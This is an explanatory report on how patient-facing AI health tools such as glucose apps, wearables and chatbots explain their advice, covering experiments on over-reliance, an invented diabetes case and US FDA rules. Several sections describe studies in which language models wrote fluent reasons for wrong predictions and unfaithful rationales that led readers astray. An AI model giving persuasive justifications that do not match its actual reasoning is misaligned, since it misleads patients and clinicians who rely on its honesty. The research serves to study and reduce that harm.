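# Explaining AI health advice to patients: what is required, how to design it and how to test it

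## AI health tools for patients and the explanations they can give

Patient-facing AI health tools are apps, wearables and chatbots that use artificial intelligence to give health advice directly to patients. Most of the advice is about daily habits, such as what to eat, when to exercise, how to sleep better and how to control a long-term illness like diabetes. "Patients" here includes healthy people, such as a runner whose watch recommends a rest day. Hospitals use similar software, but there a clinician reads the output and decides what to pass on. At home, users have to judge the advice without a clinician, using whatever the tool shows about its reasons and their own sense of their body.

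Academic research on these products is recent. He, Zheng and Ding (2023), in *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care*, found 32 studies published up to March 2023, none from before 2018. Fourteen covered apps that diagnose, eight covered apps that help people manage their own health day to day, and four covered apps that answer health questions. Several products now answer questions and coach people in the same conversation.

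### The tools on offer in late 2026

Glucose apps have the most direct data because their users wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor on the skin that measures sugar in the fluid beneath it every few minutes. Abbott's *How does Libre Assist work?* (2026) describes how one such app handles a meal. The user photographs the plate or describes it in words, and the app colours the whole meal and each ingredient green, yellow or orange for a minor, moderate or major predicted effect on glucose. For a yellow or orange meal it adds tips, such as eating the fibre before the starch. About three hours later, if the user wears an Abbott sensor, the app gives the meal a final rating based on the measured glucose. This rating is unusually useful because it lets the user check the prediction.

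Dexcom sells a glucose sensor called Stelo without a prescription to people who do not use insulin. According to Wareable's *Reimagined software kills manual food logging*, the redesigned Stelo app projects a glucose curve from a photo of a meal and traces recurring spikes to causes such as stress or poor sleep. In June 2026, US regulators extended Stelo's clearance to children aged two and over (Dexcom, 2026), so the person reading the advice may now be a parent. Roche offers a two-hour glucose forecast under its Accu-Chek brand, including the chance of levels going too low or too high. Dexcom's Smart Basal feature is much closer to treatment, and its mistakes can do far more harm than mistakes in advice about food. A clinician sets the first dose of long-acting insulin, and the app then recommends a dose every day from the sensor's readings.

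Activity and sleep coaches in wearables work from less direct signals. The newest Apple Watches compute a "readiness" score from 0 to 10 from recent activity, vital signs and sleep. Apple (2026) pairs each score with one of four recommendations, from "Recover" to "Go For It", and the watch highlights the factors that drive the score. Apple has also promised a redesigned Health app for the iPhone with personal recommendations and a "Health Age", which compares the user's measurements with their real age. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026) reported that Apple pulled the app from one software update before release and put it back into the test version of the next. On 22 November, Espósito's *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (2026) still listed it among the features to come.

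Google's Health Coach left its preview phase in May 2026, priced at $9.99 a month. Google built it on its Gemini models, and it uses data on sleep, exercise, food, menstrual cycle, local weather and, in the United States, medical records (Google, 2026). Each day it suggests what to work on, based on the user's readiness and progress and the weather forecast.

Some companies combine AI software with human care. Twin Health, which treats type 2 diabetes, uses one model to predict how a person's blood sugar and weight will respond to food, sleep, activity and medication, and another to adjust how the guidance reaches that person. A third finds medical evidence for the company's clinicians, who make the clinical decisions. Mills (2026), in *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in*, reports the results of a randomised trial with 150 adults. After a year, 71% of the Twin group had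 an A1C (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2.4% under usual care. Because the trial tested the software and the human care together, the difference can't be attributed to the AI or its explanations alone. No sensor measures pain, so programmes for chronic pain depend on users' own ratings. He and colleagues mention in their review an earlier survey of AI in participatory health that covered pain management, diabetes and hypertension.

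Chatbots reach more people than any other AI health tool for patients. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since July, adults in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which by default asks permission before using them. An early version had a separate space for health, but more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside it, so OpenAI made the connected data available in ordinary chats. Health advice can therefore appear in a conversation about something else, such as recipes, without a dedicated screen to show warnings.

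Other companies are building the same kind of link. Members of Function, a lab-testing service, can bring their results and clinicians' notes into three chatbots (Pennic, 2026, *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity*). Meta's personal agent Muse gained a connection to medical records in September (Pennic, 2026, *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). The software company Oracle now sells hospitals a patient portal that puts the record itself into plain language (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*).

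### From data to advice

Most of these tools collect inputs, make a prediction, choose a recommendation and put it into words. An error can occur at each step, and a user who asks "why?" may be asking about any one of the four.

These tools use sensor readings, photos, records and whatever the user types, all of which can contain ordinary errors. OpenAI warns that a connected medication list may still include a drug the person has stopped taking. Abbott's app lets users correct its reading of a photo in plain language, then runs the analysis again.

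The prediction is the model's estimate of something the user cannot yet see, such as the height of a glucose peak. A health coach may need several operations to make a prediction. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes how Google's system answers the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" The coach checks whether it has recent data, picks the right measurements and compares the relevant days. It then compares the result with the user's own baseline and with population figures. One AI agent fetches and analyses the data, another supplies expertise in a field such as fitness, and a third runs the conversation and writes the reply.

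A recommendation, unlike a forecast, depends on a view of what to suggest. Abbott's product expert Sunny Nagra says the team made sure that Libre Assist does not pass judgement on food or tell people not to eat something. The tip "eat the fibre first" therefore reflects company policy as well as a glucose model, and an honest explanation of it would have to mention both.

In the last step, the tool turns the choice into a colour, a score or a sentence. In both Google's and Twin Health's designs, one component analyses the data and another shapes what the user reads. This is sensible engineering, but it means the tool can give fluent reasons that don't match the calculation behind its advice.

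### Ana's dinner

An invented case makes this concrete. Ana has type 2 diabetes and wears a glucose sensor. Before dinner, a plate with rice, her app predicts that her glucose will peak at 205 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood; 11.4 mmol/L in the unit many countries use). Her target is to stay below 180. The app's predictions have a typical error of 20 mg/dL. It offers her two ways to bring the peak down:

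| What Ana does | Predicted peak (mg/dL) | Compared with her target of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the meal as planned | 205 | 25 above |
| Walks for 15 minutes after eating | 178 | 2 below |
| Eats half the rice | 170 | 10 below |

Because the predictions have some error, neither suggestion is certain to keep Ana at or below 180. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the same error applies to all three predictions. Then her chance of going above 180 is about 89% if she changes nothing, 46% if she walks and 31% if she halves the rice. The walk roughly halves her risk of missing the target, but she is still almost as likely to miss it as to meet it. An app that printed only "178" next to "target 180" would not show her this risk. To understand the risk behind those numbers, Ana needs some health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information,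 including numbers.

Ana's app also has to account for physical activity to support the claim that a walk brings 205 down to 178. Accu-Chek's two-hour forecast does not account for it. Ana can't know whether her app does unless its maker tells her.

### Explanation and disclosure

An explanation describes why the tool gave a particular piece of advice, such as "The rice is the main reason for your high forecast." A disclosure covers the tool as a whole, including its purpose, data, accuracy, limits and maker. "Our forecasts are typically off by 20" is a disclosure, although Ana needs it at the same time as the explanation.

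Disclosures differ in how useful they are. Dexcom states that the tips from Stelo's AI coach are not medical advice, which tells users something about responsibility but doesn't help them decide what to eat. Abbott is more specific, explaining in footnotes that the real effect of a meal may differ from the predicted one because of activity, stress, medication or alcohol. Roche's disclosure is the most practical of the three because it lists what the forecast leaves out, including insulin or carbohydrates that the user has not logged. Someone who has just been for a run can conclude from this list that the forecast may well be too high.

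Explanations come in five main kinds. In the table, the wording for Ana is invented like the rest of her case.

| Kind | What it is | What Ana might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | It gives how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. | "The rice raised your forecast most. Your glucose before dinner added a little." |
| Counterfactual explanation | It gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. | "With half the rice, your forecast peak would be 170 instead of 205." |
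| Example-based explanation | It shows similar past cases and how they turned out. | "The last two times you ate a plate like this, you went above 200." |
| Rule-based explanation | It states the if-then rule behind the advice. | "If your forecast is above your target, the app suggests a walk or a smaller portion." |
| Language-model explanation | It gives reasons in ordinary prose, written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. | "Your body turns rice into sugar quickly, and walking helps your muscles use it." |

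Some consumer health products already explain their results by attribution. Apple's readiness score comes with the factors behind it, and Health Age will show which factors raise or lower the figure, according to T3's *Apple Watch just got a major longevity upgrade*. Libre Assist does something similar for meals by colour-coding individual ingredients.

Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with plain advice. Abbott's tip to ask for whole grain bread would become one only if the app added the resulting forecast. Persistent users could do this themselves by entering the changed meal and checking whether the colour changes. Researchers often use a stricter definition. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes counterfactual methods as a search for the smallest change that moves a prediction to the desired result. For Ana,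 that would mean leaving out less than half the rice. If the effect grows evenly with the portion, leaving out a little over a third brings the forecast down to 180, but she would still have even odds of going over. The smallest change that gives the desired forecast may therefore be poor advice.

The other kinds of explanation could be built from existing features. Libre Assist keeps a history of named meals with their measured results, which is most of what an example-based explanation needs. A rule-based explanation of Apple's readiness advice would state the range of scores that leads to "Pace Yourself". For language-model explanations, OpenAI's launch material shows a chat that recommends a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity and a missed workout.

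Such prose reads well, but its faithfulness is the hardest to judge. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are those that produced the advice. The sentence about muscles in Ana's table is sound physiology, but it would be just as sound if her app had ignored the rice and suggested a walk only because it suggests one to everyone after dinner.

Now suppose that Ana's rice is really chopped cauliflower and the app has misread the photo, so its forecast of 205 is far too high. If she walks anyway, that is over-reliance, which means following the tool's advice when it is wrong. With some diabetes drugs, a needless walk can push glucose too low. The typical error of 20 does not help her here, because it describes ordinary evenings. The attribution does help, because it shows that rice raised the forecast, and she can look at her plate and see the mistake. If she had also drunk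 two glasses of wine and alcohol was not among the app's inputs, no attribution would mention it, and only a disclosure that the forecast leaves out alcohol would alert her. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. What does Ana need to know, in what form and at what moment, to do both?

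## How explanations work differently for patients and clinicians

What makes a good explanation depends partly on who is reading it. Ana and her doctor could both look at tonight's glucose forecast of 205 mg/dL. Her doctor knows how rice usually affects glucose and which of Ana's drugs can lower it too much. Ana knows what is on her plate and whether she had wine. The doctor has to judge whether the treatment is working, while Ana has to decide whether to eat the rice.

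| | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | Medicine, and how the illness usually runs | Their own day, body and habits |
| What they decide | A diagnosis or a change of treatment | What to do in the next hour |
| How much time they have | Minutes per patient, every few weeks or months | A moment, several times a day |
| Who answers for the result | The clinician, to the patient and the employer | Nobody, though the patient lives with it |
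| What they use an explanation for | Checking the advice and justifying a decision | Deciding whether to believe the advice |

Clinicians have a reason to ask for explanations because they are responsible for their decisions. *Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes the argument that physicians will therefore reject a tool whose results they cannot account for. A patient such as Ana doesn't have to justify her dinner to anyone, but if the advice is wrong, no colleague will catch the mistake before it affects her health.

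Patients also differ from clinicians in needing help to understand what to do next. Lutton (2026) describes a randomised comparison in which people who used an AI tool on photos of skin problems named the right condition 22.8% of the time, against 7.9% for people who searched the web. However, the AI group understood what to do next no better than the web search group.

The last row of the table matters most for design. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, researcher Orson Xu explains that an expert can weigh an explanation against existing knowledge, while someone less experienced may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Regulators also worry that patients may miss errors, and Xu's experiment shows how large the effect can be.

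### The same AI help for lay people and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians AI help with skin photos. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Each lay person looked at 12 photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged every photo twice, once with the AI's help and once without it. The researchers picked the photos so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Another saw a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction (a form of feature attribution). A third saw similar photos with the same label (an example-based explanation). The last group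 read prose by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever a separate image model had predicted, so its reasons supported a wrong answer when the prediction was wrong.

With AI help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's 83.3%. The table gives the change for each kind of help, in percentage points.

| Help shown to lay people | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
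|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model prose | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Gains and losses both increase down the table, and in every row the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. If they had helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, the gains would have risen and the losses would have fallen.

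In one case, an image model mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation described the mole's two halves as different in shape. Asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, but a reader without training may not know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

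DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers the published *Nature Medicine* article and gives the same main figures as the preprint (13.4, 21.1 and 14.6). The 8.6 figure comes from the preprint.

#### When prose wins on average

On these numbers, prose beats a bare prediction on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Compared with a bare prediction, prose adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts a further 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of right predictions, prose does better when 4.8*p* is greater than 6.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 6.5/11.3. To beat lay people's unaided judgement, the AI has to be right about 61% of the time with prose and 63% without it.

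The 58% break-even point is a rough estimate. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the extra loss from prose was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). If the extra gain is held at 4.8 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. The calculation also assumes that people would trust a much worse AI just as readily. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help.

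At the experiment's 83% AI accuracy, prose explanations still come out ahead. Per 100 photos, they add four right answers among the cases the AI gets right and about one wrong answer among the cases it gets wrong, compared with a bare prediction. This comparison treats all mistakes as equal. If an extra wrong answer does more than 3.7 times as much harm as an extra right answer does good, the bare prediction is better. That is easily possible in skin cancer, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a needless check takes up an appointment.

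Most of lay people's average gain came from harmless moles, which they became 11 points better at recognising. Since moles and melanomas were equally common, the overall gain of about 6 points implies that they became only about one point better at recognising melanomas.

Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Without AI help, these people scored 65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest, so the people with the most to gain from help were also the most likely to make mistakes when using it.

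#### Why the physicians held up

The physicians had a harder task, which was to type in their top three diagnoses for each photo from among hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and AI help added 21.5 points. The prediction alone helped them most, adding 25.8 points, and prose explanations helped least, adding 17.7, though that difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any kind of explanation. With prose explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

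Part of this resilience may come from the difficulty of the task, because someone who is right one time in nine has few right answers to give up when the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and their share of deferential participants was about 7 points higher. This measure is imperfect because it also counts people who ignored the AI and got the photo wrong by themselves, but the difference is in the same direction as in the comparison with lay people. Physicians were less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own (see the later section on timing).

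Judging a photo of skin is also very different from judging advice about dinner. A lay person shown a mole has nothing to check the AI's reasons against and does not find out afterwards who was right. Ana can check her app's reasons against her plate, and three hours later her sensor shows the actual peak. Her app's warning that she will go above 180 is also less reliable when the forecast is close to that limit. The warning is right 89% of the time when the app forecasts 205, but only 58% of the time when it forecasts 184. If the skin figures carried over to food, which nobody has shown, a persuasive explanation would do about as much harm as good at a forecast of 184.

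### When training fails to protect

Xu's physicians make a comforting story in which medical knowledge filters out bad advice. Other experiments complicate it.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students chose among five drugs by spreading 100 points across them, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also read the medical reasoning behind it. The model was right in 73.4% of cases, and the students alone in 61.7%.

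When GPT-4o was right, students who read its reasoning gave the right drug 6.3 more points than students who saw only its recommendation, but when it was wrong, they gave the right drug 4.9 fewer. Weighted by how often the model was right, the net gain was 3.3 points.

Khanna and colleagues explain this with a model of belief. A careful reader who knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should give its advice a fixed weight. A persuasive explanation multiplies that weight by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. A language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so *q* is the same on average for both, and the explanation adds weight to wrong advice too. If a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being right and the AI then recommends it, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new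 evidence, raises that chance to 82%. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations changed their beliefs as if it were 88.2% accurate, which would take the same student to 93%. When it was wrong, they still behaved as if it were 79.2% accurate.

Showing the AI's uncertainty made explanations more harmful when the AI was wrong. Explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw a split such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", compared with 3.1 points among those who saw one firm recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the percentages left students in doubt and the explanations then led them to the wrong answer. Even the students who knew most and were suitably unsure of themselves scored 12.4 points lower with explanations when the AI was wrong.

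Beginners may benefit even less from explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, and correct ones did not improve it significantly compared with no explanation.

These were all students. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 qualified physicians in Pakistan, casts doubt on whether practice makes the difference. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

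Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also did not compare kinds of explanation. It does show that flawed advice can mislead experienced physicians who have taken a course on AI's weaknesses.

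*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians, tested a different kind of warning. Half of them saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating beside each recommendation, and they reasoned significantly better than the rest. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. It may have worked where percentages failed in Khanna's experiment because it gave readers something other than the adviser's assessment of itself.

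Written reasons can mislead doctors reading images too. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, and text explanations led them to over-rely on the AI. A correct explanation could do harm when the prediction was wrong, because it led readers to accept both. Clinicians may also not benefit from an explanation that exposes a fault in the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations showing that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, did not improve their accuracy.

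The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, which tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short history. One group had no AI advice, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a plain answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

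The step-by-step group beat the group without AI by 12.2 points and the plain-answer group by 7.2. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with faulty reasons, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it about 30% of the time, no more often than the plain-answer group. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages readers from considering other diagnoses.

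Some of the advantage has other causes. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), and the lead over the plain answer shrank to 2.5 points once the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts. But the format plausibly suits these readers, because each step names something a radiologist can look for on the scan, such as enlarged lymph nodes, which makes a wrong step easy to spot. A medical degree seems to help most when the reader can check the explanation's claims immediately. For example, a dermatologist can check a statement that a mole has an irregular border, but Ana can't.

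### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want explanations, but not always the kind that developers offer. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) first showed four healthcare workers in Slovenia an existing dashboard that explained predictions with SHAP, a common feature attribution method that divides a prediction among all its inputs. The workers found the charts too complex and detailed. They asked for only the most important factors, shown in simple line charts, bar charts and text that they could also use with patients.

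The team showed a first version of its own dashboard to 11 health professionals, most with a background in nursing. Several wanted to know a patient's diet and current medication before giving advice, but the model took neither into account. One thought the automatic recommendations were too general for an individual patient. None worried about complex algorithms. They trusted the risk score because they could see the patient's blood sugar beside the recommended range.

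Patients and clinicians both prefer simple explanations, and medical knowledge does not by itself enable someone to read machine-learning charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested the same explanations on lay people and 69 medical students. Both groups found SHAP harder to understand than a simpler method that removes one input at a time and reports how the prediction changes. The difference was clearest when the simpler method's explanations were presented as text.

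It may sometimes be better not to give clinicians an AI system's reasons. *Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* points out that a ready-made rationale may cut short a physician's own thinking, which the duty to account for decisions should protect. It proposes giving physicians the relevant facts and leaving the reasoning to them.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) asked a panel of health professionals, other staff, students and patient partners at a European university hospital how much transparency they would require before adopting an AI tool. They required the least for a tool that only informed patients, more for one that informed clinicians, and the most for one that took part in treatment. That ranking fits a hospital, where a nurse can correct a mistake in a leaflet. But when Ana's app informs her, it is also choosing what she does for her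 diabetes tonight, so by the panel's own logic it belongs near the top of the scale. Learning about the limits of explainability did not ease the panel's concerns or much change what they asked for.

### One dashboard, two groups of readers

Bhattacharya and colleagues then tested the finished dashboard with both groups, 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes, in an online study. The dashboard predicted a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes from medical records and a questionnaire. It showed the risk level, how the person's measurements compared with recommended ranges and other patients, the main risk factors, recommendations and how the risk had changed over time. The recommendations were counterfactual explanations, which the team limited to changes in things a person can control, such as weight or exercise. Without this limit, the algorithm can generate impossible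 advice, such as becoming 30 years younger.

| Task | Professionals who answered correctly | Patients who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a person's risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest actions to lower the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Say why the system rated a risk high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a person with the recommended ranges and with other patients | 73% | 65% |

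Patients did fairly well, but they found it easier to choose the right answer than to justify it. In the second task, 31 of the 45 professionals gave a correct action with an adequate reason, compared with only 23 of the 51 patients. Among patients over 50, 58% could not give an adequate reason. Yet 65% of patients rated the list of recommendations very easy to understand, compared with 62% of professionals, so a builder who relied on such ratings would have missed the gap between the two groups.

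Professionals mostly based their answers on the measurements and their own knowledge, and some of those interviewed earlier had skipped the list because they found it too generic. Among patients, 69% used the list to choose an action, and some then looked at the measurements to see why that action would help.

The comparison put patients at a disadvantage because the team had designed the dashboard for professionals and the tasks were ones professionals do, such as identifying which of several strangers was in the most danger. Ana will never need to do that. She might find the reasons easier to follow if they were about her own data, but this study did not test that.

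### Ana's forecast, written twice

Ana's case can now take two forms. Suppose that her app also sends a summary to her doctor, with her consent. Before the next appointment, the doctor might read:

> Ana has type 2 diabetes. Her glucose is forecast to peak at 205 mg/dL after dinner (standard deviation of error 20), and her target is below 180. Her chance of exceeding the target is 89% with dinner as planned, 46% with a 15-minute walk and 31% with half the rice. The main contributor is the rice, which was identified from a photo and not confirmed by Ana. Her measured peak was above 180 after 9 of her last 14 dinners, including 7 of the 8 with rice. She walked after 2 of the 8 rice dinners, and her peak stayed below 180 after 1 of those 2. The model does not account for alcohol or changes in medication.

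At the table, Ana would read:

> Is this rice? If not, tap to correct it. If it is, your glucose will probably go above 180 tonight, mainly because of the rice. Eating half of the rice gives you about a 7 in 10 chance of staying below 180. Eating all of it and then walking for 15 minutes gives you about an even chance. If you use insulin or another drug that can cause lows, follow your care plan before you change the meal or go for a walk. This forecast doesn't account for alcohol, so don't rely on it if you have been drinking.

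Ana's version opens with the photo so that she can catch a misread plate before she reads any reasons to believe the forecast. Her doctor cannot check the plate, and the lay people in Xu's experiment had no such fact to check. The doctor's version presents the same uncertainty as a note on data quality, because someone who has to justify a decision will want that on record.

The doctor's version covers two weeks because a change of treatment should not be based on one dinner. High peaks followed seven of the eight rice dinners but only two of the other six, which suggests talking about rice first. High peaks after every kind of dinner would be more of a reason to look at the medication. None of this helps Ana decide what to eat tonight. The summary also reports her walks so that the doctor can see whether she uses the advice and whether it works, and Ana should know that they are included.

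Both versions state the odds. The doctor gets the error and the percentages, and can judge how far to trust them. Ana gets the chance of success beside each action, so she can choose between eating half the rice and taking a walk without doing any sums. The results from Khanna's students suggest that odds alone may not protect her if the surrounding prose is persuasive enough, so her version gives only one short reason, about something on her plate.

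Neither version includes the earlier sentence about muscles using sugar. Ana's doctor already knows it, and for Ana it would make the walk sound like a better idea without helping her notice a mistake. She could get it on request, as general information about diabetes.

Only Ana's version mentions drugs that cause lows. Her doctor can see her prescriptions, but the app's list may be out of date, so it is safer to give her a rule that works whatever she takes. A tool with a confirmed medication list could leave out that line for people who don't need it, giving them less to read at mealtime.

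Both versions mention alcohol. The doctor only needs to know that the model leaves it out. Ana's version adds what to do about it, because the patients who used the dashboard were better at choosing an action than at working out the reason behind it.

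## Working out which legal duties apply

The law may treat the text Ana reads at dinner as a wellness tip or as the output of a medical device. To work out which duties apply, a builder has to answer three questions in order: whether the tool is a medical device, whether the law counts the patient as its user, and what the maker must tell that user. The answers differ between the United States and the European Union, but neither jurisdiction gives Ana a general right to know why her app suggested less rice.

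### US law and decision support for professionals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing a disease, whether or not it contains AI. Makers of many devices must send the FDA evidence, called a premarket submission, before selling them. After that, they must follow rules on labelling, manufacturing quality and reporting harm.

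In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some software out of the definition of a medical device. Its exclusion for decision-support software depends on an explanation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or lab tests. It must work from medical information such as records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

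FDA's advice on the last condition would serve as a specification for a good explanation. The software should name its inputs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested the algorithm, and show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing value. It should put the information that matters most to the decision first. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options for lung patients based on their daily steps, and shows the doctor how many days of step data are missing. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify for the exclusion, partly because it does not show the doctor which variables drove its suggestion.

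Ana's app could do all of this and still not qualify for the exclusion, because Ana is not a health professional. FDA states that software giving decision-support recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The summary for Ana's doctor would not qualify either, because it analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor. FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but repeated monitor readings as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns remains a device. The exclusion also leaves out urgent decisions, on the grounds that there is no time to check the reasoning.

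The January 2026 revision of this guidance relaxed some rules for professionals' software, for example by tolerating a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it added nothing for patients. According to the law firm Covington, FDA's drafts of the guidance before the 2022 edition had proposed leniency for some consumer decision support, but the agency dropped it. FDA's older policy on mobile medical apps therefore still matters. Under the 2022 edition of that policy, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that helps patients manage a condition without giving specific treatment suggestions. The agency planned to revise the policy in its 2026 fiscal year.

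### The general wellness route

The Cures Act's other relevant exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also revised in January, claims about weight, fitness, sleep or stress qualify if they mention no disease. A maker may also mention a long-term illness, but only in approved wording, such as saying that a healthy habit "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes, and only where the medical profession generally accepts the link.

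According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software with no disease claim falls outside the definition of a device. Software that mentions a disease falls under "enforcement discretion", meaning that FDA could apply the device rules but does not intend to. A company relying on discretion has less security, because FDA could start applying the rules without a change in the law.

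The product must also be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin, even if its claims are about wellness. FDA's example of a product that does not qualify is a wearable with microneedles that estimates glucose to show people without diabetes how food affects them. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reported the opposite, so builders who have read only the news coverage should check the guidance.

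The January revision did extend the route to sensors that stay outside the skin. It followed a dispute with Whoop, which makes fitness bands. FDA had warned the company in July 2025 for selling a blood pressure feature without clearance, and Whoop argued that the feature was for wellness. FDA now accepts a wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure to assess activity and recovery, if the maker has validated the values and does not suggest a medical use.

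FDA notes that coverage by its wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A wellness product that measures the body may tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. "Your glucose will probably go above 180 tonight" breaks the rule on thresholds. A maker who wants to keep a product under the policy therefore has a reason to replace that message with something vaguer, such as an orange dot, which would leave Ana less able to judge the advice.

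Consumer law still applies to tools outside FDA's oversight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against health claims that are deceptive or lack evidence. State laws add other duties, which may also depend on whether a professional is involved. Since 2025, California has required health facilities and doctors' practices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. That duty does not apply to a company that sells an app directly to Ana.

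#### Dexcom's own assessment

Companies do much of this classification themselves, as Dexcom did with an AI feature. In December 2024 the company added generative AI to the weekly reports from its Stelo glucose sensor. MedTech Dive reported that the feature used Google's Gemini models to give personal tips and recommendations on diet, exercise and sleep. A Dexcom spokesperson said that the company had assessed the feature against FDA guidance and that the feature did not need a premarket submission.

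The spokesperson also said that the feature gave no medical advice or recommendations, while Dexcom advertised "actionable insights" into how users' habits affect their glucose. Both descriptions may be defensible. A weekly note that someone's glucose tends to rise after late dinners is easier to call education than a forecast of how tonight's dinner will affect their glucose, with two ways to lower it. But FDA's clearance of the sensor covers people with type 2 diabetes, so some readers were using the tips to manage a disease.

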